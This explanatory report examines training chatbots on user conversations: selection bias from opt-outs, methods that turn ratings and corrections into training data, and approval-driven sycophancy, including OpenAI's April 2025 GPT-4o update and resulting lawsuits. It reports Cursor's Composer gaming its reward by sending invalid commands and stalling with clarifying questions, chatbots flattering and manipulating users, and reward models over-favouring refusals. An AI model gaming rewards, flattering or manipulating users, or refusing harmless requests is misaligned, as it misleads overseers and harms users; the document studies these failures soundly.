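The people who remained were easier to track, and the share of identifiers that the company saw repeatedly rose by 8%. Before the law, privacy-conscious people had often deleted their cookies or used private browsing, so each visit looked like a new customer who never returned. Once they could refuse tracking outright, these false customers disappeared from the data. Aridor and colleagues also consider another explanation, that people who rarely used a website trusted it less and were more likely to refuse. Revenue fell at first, but advertisers then bid more for the remaining customers, and the overall loss was not statistically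 significant. The company's predictions of who would buy did not become significantly worse either.

So refusals can remove noise as well as information. Something similar could happen with chatbots if wary users would enter false details or disguise their questions when they couldn't opt out of training. But people who refused cookies no longer saw the advertising company's advertisements, so its predictions only had to work for those who stayed. People who opt out of training still use the chatbot, and get answers from a model that learned from other people.

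### The size of the error

A short formula shows how refusals distort an average. Let Y be the trait being measured, for example 1 if a conversation is about a sensitive subject and 0 if not. Let R be 1 if the conversation stays in the data and 0 if the user withholds it, and let f be the share of conversations that stay.

The average of Y among the conversations that stay is the average of R × Y over all conversations, divided by f. The covariance of R and Y measures how far the two vary together, and equals the average of R × Y minus f times the average of Y. Subtracting the true average from the observed one therefore gives

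bias = Cov(R, Y) / f.

If staying in has nothing to do with the trait, the covariance is zero and so is the bias, even if most people leave. If people with the trait are more likely to leave, the covariance is negative and the data understates the trait. The same quantity can be written as

bias = (1 − f) × (average among those who stay − average among those who leave).

In the prostate study, 44% of the men did not consent, and the cancer rate was about 11 percentage points lower among those who did. Multiplying the two gives a bias of about −5 points, which matches the actual gap between the rate among consenting men (58%) and the rate among all the men (63%).

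In an invented example for a chatbot, 80 of every 1,000 conversations (8%) are sensitive. Users withhold 40% of the sensitive conversations and 10% of the rest. That leaves 48 sensitive conversations out of 876, so the sensitive share falls from 8% to 5.5%. The covariance is −0.0221, and dividing it by 0.876 gives the same drop of 2.5 points.

The effect on a model depends on how the company uses the data. A company with a billion conversations would still have 48 million sensitive ones, which is plenty to train on. The lower share matters more if the company weights subjects in training by how often they appear in the raw data, or uses the data to estimate how often a new model will face sensitive requests. That estimate would be nearly a third too low.

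### Why a huge dataset does not cure the bias

In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng rewrote the bias formula in a way that separates three causes of error:

error = ρ × σ × √((1 − f) / f).

Here ρ is the correlation, from −1 to 1, between staying in the data and having the trait, and σ is the trait's standard deviation, which measures how much it varies between conversations. The last term depends only on the share of conversations that stay. The formula follows from the previous one because a covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)).

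In the example, ρ is −0.247, σ is 0.271 and the last term is 0.376. Their product is −0.025, the same 2.5-point error as before.

The number of conversations does not appear in the formula, so a company that grows from a million conversations to a billion will make the same error if the same kinds of people keep opting out at the same rate. In a random sample, chance alone decides who is included, and the correlation is typically about 1 divided by the square root of the population, or about 0.00003 for a billion conversations. When people choose for themselves whether to stay, the correlation can easily be thousands of times larger, and it does not shrink as the service grows.

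A random sample of f / ((1 − f) × ρ²) conversations would typically give an estimate that is just as far off. In this example, that is about 116 conversations. The company could therefore estimate how common sensitive conversations are as accurately from 116 conversations picked at random from all of them as from 876 million self-selected ones.

With the participation rates from the vaccination trial, the last term of the formula is about 1.9 under opt-in and 0.21 under opt-out, so the same correlation would cause an error nine times larger under opt-in. The correlation might not be the same, since people who volunteer may differ from the rest in other ways than people who refuse. Still, data quality is a serious argument for opt-out. Opt-out produces the smaller error because so many people never make a choice, which is also the main objection to it as a form of consent.

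### How opt-outs can reverse a majority

Selection bias can make an estimate more than slightly wrong. Suppose a chatbot sometimes offers two answers, one blunt and one gentle, and its users fall into two groups with different tastes. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Group | Share of all users | How often they choose the blunt answer | Opt-out rate | Share of users left in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
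| Mostly prefer blunt answers | 45% | 80% | 30% | 37.6% |
| Mostly prefer gentle answers | 55% | 30% | 5% | 62.4% |

If everyone's choices counted, the blunt answer would win 52.5% of the time (0.45 × 80% + 0.55 × 30%). After the opt-outs, it wins 48.8% of the time, so the majority in the data favors the other answer even though no user's preference has changed.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model fitted to everyone's choices scores the blunt answer 0.10 points higher than the other answer, but a model fitted only to the choices left after the opt-outs scores it 0.05 points lower.

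Both gaps are small, but training can magnify them. Under a common version of the limit that keeps a chatbot close to its starting point, optimal training multiplies the chatbot's starting odds of giving one answer rather than the other by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in score and β sets the strength of the limit. If the chatbot starts out giving each kind of answer half the time and β is 0.1, it would give blunt answers 73% of the time after training on the full data, but 38% of the time after training on the data left after opt-outs. People who opted out and prefer blunt answers would get the gentler chatbot too.

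More data would make the company more confident in the wrong result without correcting it. With 10 million independent comparisons, the usual margin of error around 48.8% is about 0.03 percentage points. That margin covers only chance variation among the users who stayed, so it leaves out any error caused by the absence of those who opted out.

The reversal requires a fairly large gap between the two groups' opt-out rates. If 5% of the second group opts out, more than about 23% of the first group must opt out to change the majority. If only 5% of all users opted out, the blunt answer would still lead with 51.1%, even if all of those users belonged to the first group.

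A published opt-out rate would be useful even without any information about who opts out. Suppose a company finds that the users in its data choose blunt answers half the time, and that 5% of users have opted out. The true figure for all users could be anywhere from 47.5%, if the missing users would never choose the blunt answer, to 52.5%, if they always would. With an opt-out rate of 30%, the range would be 35% to 65%. Outsiders need the rate to judge whether opt-outs could have overturned a finding.

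### Other people missing from the data

Several other groups of chatbot users are also missing from the training data or heavily underrepresented in it, and some of these gaps may be larger than the one left by opt-outs.

Business customers are probably the most important missing group. Providers generally exclude their conversations by default, so the consumer data contains a smaller share of professional work than chatbot use as a whole. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which gives usage statistics up to September 2026, covers only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans and warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical uses. Employees who use personal accounts for work supply some of the missing data, but a hospital or bank that forbids this may contribute almost none.

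Providers exclude children and teenagers from training data to different degrees. Excluding them protects people who are less able to judge the consequences of sharing, and few would want companies to include them just to make the data more representative. But a chatbot that teenagers use may therefore have learned how to respond mainly from adults.

Users who leave training on can still withhold single conversations, for example by asking a medical question in one of OpenAI's temporary chats or by deleting the conversation afterwards. Users make these choices with a particular subject in mind, so the correlation in Meng's formula between a conversation's sensitivity and its absence from the data is probably stronger. These choices may therefore distort the data more than account-wide opt-outs that remove as many conversations.

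Even if nobody opted out, the data would still be missing countries where the provider does not operate, and it might have too little from countries with few users to reveal much about local needs. OpenAI leaves both kinds of country off its map of ChatGPT use.

The most severe selection may be among users who allow training. A company that trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings learns only from the people who give them. If users rate one answer in a hundred, the last term in Meng's formula is about 10, compared with 0.38 in the example of the sensitive conversations. A correlation of the same size between rating an answer and liking it would cause an error about 26 times as large. Ratings can also be careless or mistaken, which is a separate problem.

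Even with the same set of users, a company's sampling method affects the results. OpenAI sampled individual messages at random for its follow-up dataset, whereas the earlier study sampled conversations and then took a message from each. OpenAI notes that some of the reported shares differ as a result. Sampling by message gives more weight to long conversations, so a user who spends an afternoon debugging a program counts for far more than one who asks for a single translation. People who build training datasets make the same choice, even if they don't do so deliberately.

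### When reweighting works

Statisticians often correct selection bias by giving more weight to people who resemble those missing from the data. In the standard method, each conversation gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability that a conversation of its kind stays in the data. To apply this to a reward model, a developer multiplies the penalty for each comparison by its weight, so mistakes on underrepresented groups count more.

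In the first example, 60% of sensitive conversations and 90% of the others stay in the data, so their weights are 1.67 (1/0.6) and 1.11 (1/0.9). The 48 remaining sensitive conversations then count as 80 and the 828 others as 920, which restores the true sensitive share of 8%.

For this to work, the company has to know how likely each kind of conversation is to stay in the training data. It could count opted-out accounts by country, subscription plan or language without reading any conversations. Counting sensitive conversations among people who refused training is more awkward, because the company would have to run a classifier over their chats, which some users would regard as another use of the data they had tried to protect.

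Reweighting also depends on the missing conversations in each group being similar to those that remain. Suppose that half of the 80 sensitive conversations concern embarrassing but minor matters, and the other half concern violence or serious illness. Users withhold 20% of the minor conversations and 60% of the serious ones, so 32 minor and 16 serious conversations remain. The overall withholding rate is still 40%, and a weight of 1.67 still brings the total back to 80. But serious conversations make up a third of the reweighted total rather than half, because the same weight applies to both kinds.

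The prostate study is an example of this. The men who consented were similar in race to those who did not, and Zheng and colleagues also adjusted for age, year of biopsy and several clinical measurements, but the difference in cancer risk remained. In their main adjusted result, the odds of cancer among consenting men were 0.41 times those among the others. That figure may overstate the difference, because the ratios were closer to 1 when they analysed non-Black men (0.53) and Black men (0.78) separately, and the result for Black men could be due to chance. Even so, weighting by the recorded characteristics would probably not have removed the bias. A chatbot company usually knows less about its users than a hospital knows about its patients, and account details don't show which users prefer blunt answers.

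Weighting can't correct for a group that has no members left in the data, because there are no records to weight. In *The impact of consent on observational research*, Macleod and Watt (2008) re-examined a study of breast cancer care in which they had read patients' records without consent and later asked for consent to a questionnaire. When they kept only the women who had consented, the data contained no one whose cancer was locally advanced or had spread by diagnosis. Likewise, if a model is trained only on adults' conversations, weighting can't make up for the missing teenagers.

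Groups whose members have almost all opted out cause a milder form of the problem. If only 1% of a group stays, each remaining member gets a weight of 100, and one person's odd preferences can noticeably affect the reward model. Developers can cap the weights to prevent this, but then some of the original bias returns. It may be better to recruit people from the missing group and pay them to talk to the chatbot or rate its answers. These recruits would also know what they are agreeing to, although they may behave differently from people with a real problem to solve.

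### Tests on language models

No published experiment appears to have measured how chatbot users' opt-outs change a trained model. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), the nearest test, compares models trained with and without web pages whose publishers had asked not to be crawled. The models had 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Leaving out the pages covered by such requests as of January 2025 made almost no difference to the models' general knowledge. Leaving out the major publishers made the models worse in specialized fields such as biomedical research.

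This pattern makes sense for facts, because many websites repeat common knowledge and only a few hold specialist material. It is reasonable to expect a similar pattern for common and rare requests in chatbot data. But the experiment tested pretraining on published text and measured what the models knew, not whose preferences a reward model learns. A model can still learn a missing fact if another website repeats it, but the remaining users may not share the missing users' preferences.

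A provider could run a more direct test without using anyone's conversations against their wishes. It could start with data from users who allow training, remove some users in patterns that imitate plausible opt-outs, and train one reward model on the full set and another on the remainder. Comparing the two models' scores on the same answers would show how much each pattern changes the scores and whether reweighting corrects for it. The provider would still have to guess which pattern resembles its real opt-outs. It could narrow the guess by offering a random sample of users who have opted out a short paid survey about how they like the chatbot to answer, though some would decline.

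## How conversations are turned into training, and what they add

The conversations that remain after opt-outs show what users typed and what the chatbot replied, but not which replies were good. To train on them, a company has to choose a manageable number, look for signs of how users received each reply, and turn those signs into examples. It then updates the model and tests it.

### From log to training set

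Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* paper (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), one of the fuller accounts of this process, describes how the company improved the models behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, the team filtered the new conversations for privacy and safety. It converted the remaining prompts into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and used them to remove near-duplicates. It then adjusted the mix so that at least 10% of the sample came from the first turn of a conversation and no character supplied more than 3%.

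Users mainly supplied the prompts, and trained annotators did most of the judging. The annotators ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were and rewrote poor ones, and Meta used the rankings to train its main reward model. Meta also trained models to predict user behaviour, such as giving a thumbs up or continuing the conversation within ten minutes. It gave these predictions a smaller role because this behaviour was still a noisy signal after extensive filtering.

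Meta tested each new model for a week on randomly chosen users. The project's stated goal was to increase engagement, and seven of the eight models Meta released this way did so. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth of engagement and 19.4% in depth. Successive versions differed in many ways, so these tests do not show how much the conversations contributed.

### Ratings

Another Meta team tested the effect of ratings more directly. Users of Meta AI, the company's general assistant, can attach a heart to a reply, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million replies, 100,000 of which had hearts. The model estimates the probability of a heart from the latest reply and up to ten turns of conversation. The team used a much higher share of replies with hearts than occurs naturally,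 because a model trained on the natural mix could be right 99.9% of the time by never predicting a heart.

The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight of this score, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights for helpfulness and safety, both scored by reward models trained on annotators' judgements, stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

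Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and 28% with the higher one, which took them from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies in the second case. The helpfulness score fell by 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one. The 95% range for the smaller gain in hearts is roughly 1% to 19%, and the true range is probably wider because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one user may send many. In the most heavily trained version, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes said goodbye before the user had finished. People often give hearts at the end of a conversation, so the training had rewarded farewells.

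Training on users' heart reactions risks encouraging sycophancy. The reactions also carry little information, because they don't show what the user liked or how a poor reply should change.

### Follow-up messages

A correction can supply both. Two 2024 papers, one by Shachar Don-Yehiya's team and one introducing the WildFeedback dataset, showed that language models could find such messages in chat logs. Don-Yehiya's team sorted complaints into four kinds: the user rephrases the request, points out an error without correcting it, points out an error and corrects it, or asks for missing information.

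Estimates of how often users give feedback in follow-up messages depend on what counts as feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. About 36% of messages after the opening request retried it with some feedback, including simple clarifications. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) looked for clearer signs of dissatisfaction in the same collection and found them in 17% of follow-ups. Both studies found praise in only 1% to 2%.

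An invented example shows how a correction becomes training data. A user asks for a city's latest housebuilding figures, and the chatbot gives the totals for 2023. The user writes, "no, I meant the 2024 figures". Jin and colleagues' first method, user-guided rewrites, would handle this in five steps:

1. A language model labels the message as a new attempt with feedback on the previous answer.
2. The chatbot receives the request, its old answer and the correction, and writes a new answer with the 2024 figures.
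3. The system attaches both answers to the original request, marking the new one as preferred and the old one as rejected. It leaves the correction out, so the chatbot has to learn to give the 2024 figures without being told.
4. A reward model scores both answers, and the system discards the pair if the new answer scores lower. A further filter removes low-quality examples.
5. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

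The last step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model during the update itself. Let π be the probability that the chatbot gives an answer, and π₀ the probability that a frozen copy from before training gives it. The penalty for the pair is

−log σ(β × [log(π(new) / π₀(new)) − log(π(old) / π₀(old))]).

This penalty has the same form as the reward model's, but it uses changes in probability instead of scores. At the start, the chatbot and its copy are identical, so the bracket is zero and the penalty is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the new answer and halves that of the old one, the bracket rises to 1.39 and, with β set to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.63.

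The example is good training data if the user meant 2024 by "latest". If the user had asked only for "the figures", the pair would teach the chatbot to guess a year instead of asking or stating which year it was using. The chatbot may also lack the 2024 figures when it writes the new answer. If it invents them, the reward model may still score the new answer higher, because it can't look them up either.

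Jin and colleagues' second method, user-based rewards, covers requests that drew no feedback. A language model summarizes a user's past conversations as a "persona", for example someone who likes statistics. The chatbot writes 64 answers to a request, a reward model scores them using the persona, and the best and worst answers become a pair for training. The method requires linking one person's conversations over time, which is harder when companies separate chats from accounts to protect privacy.

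### How much the feedback itself adds

Jin and colleagues also trained models on the same kinds of request without the personal information. In one comparison the chatbot rewrote its answers without seeing the complaint, and in another the reward model did not see the persona. They started with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The first results column in the table shows how often a language model, judging on the user's behalf, preferred the new answer to ChatGPT's original. The other two columns show results on standard tests of how well a chatbot responds to requests.

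| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites guided by the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |
| Rewards without the persona | 47.9% | 77.0% | 64.4 |
| Rewards based on the persona | 51.3% | 77.9% | 64.3 |

Rewriting with the complaint gained 19.5 points in the first column, compared with 13.8 without it. The complaints account for less than a third of the improvement, and for almost none of it on the standard tests. The results for personas are similar. Most of the benefit came from training on real requests, while users' reactions mainly helped the chatbot suit particular users.

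The quality filter also mattered a great deal. In a separate comparison, training on user-guided rewrites raised scores by 23.4 points with the filter and 2.5 without it. The filter used a conventional reward model, which developers usually train on large sets of annotated comparisons, so the method still depended on annotators.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using complaints could make training worse. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than the ones they were training, write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints. It wrote one set without seeing the complaints and another after reading them, and the researchers trained two small models to imitate each set. With WildChat data, the complaints helped one model on MT-Bench, a test of 80 short questions, where it scored 6.86 out of 10 with them and 6.38 without. On WildBench,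 which has longer and more complex questions, the same model scored 23.4 with the complaints and 28.0 without them, compared with 26.0 before this training.

One possible reason is that WildBench's questions already state what the user wants. A model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. Liu, Zhang and Choi also found that praise was a poor guide to quality, since some users praised a chatbot for complying with an improper request.

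Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) dispute the conclusion that this feedback is mostly noise. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, they argue that the language models used as judges miss the improvement. They set aside complaints that reflected one person's wishes, such as one from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and only later said it should be vegan, which left 47.9% of the complaints. Two models then revised 1,000 of the original answers with and without the complaint. Seeing it raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. But when only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, a judge picked that revision just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

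There is fairly good evidence that complaints help to repair an answer, but the size of the effect on real conversations is uncertain. The automatic check tested whether a revision dealt with the complaint, which favours the revision whose writer had read it. It also agreed only weakly with a human check on real conversations (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), although it agreed strongly (0.81) on answers that the researchers had deliberately damaged.

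The judges' not seeing the complaint also does not fully explain the earlier result. In one of Liu, Zhang and Choi's comparisons, the reward model did see the complaint and still chose the answer based on it only 48% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train a model on the revisions, so their experiment does not show whether one user's complaint improves the answer the next user gets.

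### Training on the reply without a rewrite

The most promising successor to these methods does without the rewritten answer. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, run the same model over its old answer twice, once with only the conversation up to that point and once with the user's next message added. For each word, or part of a word, they compute

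log(probability with the next message / probability without it).

Suppose the chatbot gave "2023" a probability of 60% when it had only the request, and 3% when it also had the correction. The result is about −3, so training makes "2023" less likely in that position. Training has almost no effect on words whose probability barely changes. If the user had changed the subject and asked for 27 × 4, nearly all the values would be close to zero. The method also doesn't generate a new answer in which a model could make up the 2024 figures.

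The team trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for WildFeedback because they showed signs of feedback. The model's score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. It also improved slightly in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. With 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, the gains on AlpacaEval and IFEval were only 1.4 and 0.6 points, and the score for mathematics and coding fell by 0.6 points.

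These gains are modest, but they came from users' replies without new annotations or a separate reward model. Training on the logged answers by imitation worked much worse. It cut a smaller model's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, partly because some of the answers came from older, weaker versions of ChatGPT. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge a serious weakness in their method, which cannot by itself distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to push the model towards harmful behaviour.

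### Actions

Many users never rate or correct an answer, but they may copy it, edit it or run it. These actions are plentiful but hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that such data contains no definite negatives, because a user who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it or may just have read it. Users also copy some kinds of answer more than others, regardless of quality. The paper proposes a statistical correction that separates whether a user liked an answer from whether the user was inclined to act at all.

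More detailed tracking can reveal more about users' preferences, but it intrudes further on their privacy. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 online workers and tracked their gaze by webcam. With these signals added, a reward model correctly predicted which answer people preferred 64% of the time, up from 55%.

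Code editors have a clearer signal, because a programmer either accepts a suggestion or doesn't. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has used this to train its models while people work with them. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a report from September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

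0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A model trained to maximize this reward will therefore make a suggestion only if it estimates a more than 25% chance that the user will accept it. The training method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases an update, collects users' reactions and trains again. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes over the same amount of work, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the benefit was fewer interruptions.

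In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for Composer, its agent for larger programming tasks, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues). Cursor says it can turn billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from live use into rewards, update the model, check it on internal tests and release it in about five hours. In a live comparison with users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The new version was also 10.3% faster, which may itself have pleased users. The report gives no margins of error.

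Cursor also found that Composer had learned to exploit flaws in the reward in two ways. At first Cursor discarded examples in which Composer sent a tool an invalid command. Discarded examples carried no penalty, so Composer began to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures and the second by changing the reward.

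### Annotators, AI feedback and written principles

Companies have other ways to get judgements about answers, such as paid annotation. The closest comparison with it comes from Peng and colleagues, who trained a reward model on 186,000 WildChat replies. A language model sorted users' reactions into four levels, from outright rejection to clear satisfaction, and the reward model learned to predict the level. On a difficult test in which style can disguise a wrong answer, it picked the correct answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. It was less successful at predicting which answers people prefer, scoring 62.5% while the best conventional model scored 64.6%. On RewardBench, a broader test, seven of the eight conventional models scored higher than it did.

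User feedback can therefore compete with annotators' preference judgments as training data on some tasks. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because Peng and colleagues built their reward model on Qwen3, which is newer than the models behind most competing reward models.

Feedback from AI models is cheaper still and does not require user conversations. It accounts for much of the gain in Jin and colleagues' experiment, where the chatbot improved by rewriting its own answers. Developers can also simulate users. *UserRL* (2025) trained agents with language models playing the users, and some of the improvement carried over to real people. Cursor's engineers still prefer real use because, they say, programmers are much harder to simulate than their computers.

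Don-Yehiya and colleagues give a reason why AI feedback may not fully replace users. They had a large model judge pairs of answers in which only one was correct. It picked the correct one 87.7% of the time on problems it could fix without help, but 72.2% of the time on problems it could fix only with feedback. A model therefore has some of the same weaknesses when judging answers as when writing them. Stronger models need less help, as the larger model's smaller gain from complaints suggests, but even they can't tell which year a user had in mind if the request gives no clue.

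Models can also be trained on written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a list of rules. The list can include a rule that a chatbot should refuse to help with a crime even if the user complains, which the model would not learn from complaints alone. But user conversations can reveal problems that the list can't, such as a chatbot that keeps giving users last year's figures. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest combining user feedback with written principles by giving the model principles for interpreting a user's reply, but published comparisons of the two are hard to find.

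Providers have also published little that compares models trained with and without user conversations. Han and colleagues came closest, but their baseline used some prompts from real users, so they measured the effect of heart reactions, not of conversations. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, began training on individual users' Copilot data by default on 24 April 2026. According to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*, GitHub said that training on Microsoft employees' data had already raised acceptance rates. Later releases are no easier to interpret. For example, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes that model's improvement to a combination of more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods.

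### Which gains concern alignment

Many of these results don't measure alignment. Hearts and longer conversations show that users are pleased or engaged, but Han and colleagues' experiment shows that hearts can rise while helpfulness falls. A code edit that users keep is better evidence of useful work, but it mostly reflects capability.

The clearest alignment benefit is that models get better at following what users ask for. When Jin and colleagues measured this separately, the judge preferred the chatbot's answers to ChatGPT's 45.5% of the time after training on rewrites guided by complaints, compared with 41.3% after training on rewrites without them. The 1.1-point gain on IFEval also suggests an improvement in following instructions. Both improvements are small and come from models far weaker than the ones people now use.

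These methods seem less likely to teach a chatbot to admit mistakes. In the housebuilding example, the training pair ends before the user's correction, so it teaches the chatbot to avoid the mistake but not to admit it. To teach that, a developer would need examples of good replies to corrections, including some where the user is wrong.

Raw feedback on refusals can do harm, because people tend to react badly even when a chatbot is right to refuse. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find such cases and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of their data. With this correction, a smaller version of their reward model preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer 90.4% of the time, up from 28.5% without it. But the correction also made the reward model favour refusals too much, and its accuracy in choosing a helpful answer to a harmless request fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. Han and colleagues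 tried to filter similar cases out of their heart data, saw little improvement, and relied on the separate safety score instead.

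## How training on users' approval can produce flattery and manipulation

Users dislike proper refusals, and they also give good ratings to some answers that are bad for them. If flattering replies get slightly more thumbs up than honest ones, training on those ratings will produce more flattery, even if nobody at the company wants it.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why users reward flattering or manipulative answers. People like to have their views confirmed. They can rate an answer at once, while the harm from bad advice may take months to appear. They often can't see what a chatbot has done, such as whether it really booked a flight. A few also give misleading ratings on purpose. Collecting more ratings would not solve these problems. Having every user rate every answer would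 remove selection bias, but people would still like answers that agree with them.

### How a small weight can reverse the choice

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he was right to skip his sister's wedding because she owed him money. An honest reply tells him that he treated her unfairly and suggests an apology. A flattering one praises him for standing up for himself. The developer scores both replies with a main reward model, trained on the judgements of reviewers who follow written guidelines, and with an approval model, trained on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The total is

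total score = main score + w × approval score,

where w is the weight on approval.

The main model scores the honest reply 0.2 points higher, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means 55% of reviewers would prefer it. The approval model scores the flattering reply 1 point higher, which means 73% of users would prefer that one. With a weight of w on the approval score, the honest reply's overall lead is 0.2 − w, so the flattering reply scores higher overall when w is above 0.2.

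The table shows the effect on a chatbot that starts out giving each reply half the time. The calculation uses the earlier formula for optimal training, with β again set to 0.1. All the numbers are invented.

| Weight on approval | Honest reply's lead | Share of honest replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 73% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 27% |

A weight of 0.3 is enough to reverse the choice here because the reviewers are almost evenly split, even though a point from the main model still counts more than three times as much as a point from the approval model. If the man had asked whether two medicines were safe together, and 95% of reviewers preferred the accurate warning, the main model would score the warning about 2.9 points higher. With the same approval scores, the false reassurance would score higher overall only if the weight were more than 2.9.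 Training on approval is therefore likely to cause harm first in personal advice, where reviewers disagree and no answer is provably correct, and tests of mathematics or coding would not reveal that harm.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two explanations within about a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, gave more detail on 2 May.

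OpenAI had combined several changes in the update, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also made the problem worse in some cases. OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not say how the reward signals were weighted or compare the update with a version trained without the ratings, so the ratings' contribution is unknown.

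The new model had generally looked good in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which the company gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to confirm their impression. It released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

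The A/B test was unlikely to expose the problem because it favoured much the same behaviour as the new reward signal. It measured ratings, preferences between two answers and how much people used the product, so a model that had learned to please users would pass.

OpenAI had concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours.

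OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would take testers' impressions more seriously, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even small changes. In its first explanation, OpenAI had promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily in training.

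*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March 2025, before the update, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people describing incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The new reward signal therefore cannot explain all of ChatGPT's sycophancy. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, similarly argues that the update made an existing pattern much worse.

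Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarizes reporting based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The reporters found that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about that spring's model, and that the company overruled the team when A/B tests showed users coming back. This is a more serious warning than the vague unease OpenAI described, but in both accounts the company gave more weight to users' reactions than to its own experts' doubts.

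### The lawsuits

The same investigation identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. These cases do not show how often ChatGPT causes a crisis, since some of its hundreds of millions of users would have had one anyway.

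By December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in California, some of them from bereaved families, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes one in which the father of a 15-year-old boy says ChatGPT led his son to believe that someone with the boy's character was bound to suffer.

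On 14 October 2026, eight US states filed coordinated suits against OpenAI, mainly accusing it of making unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June.

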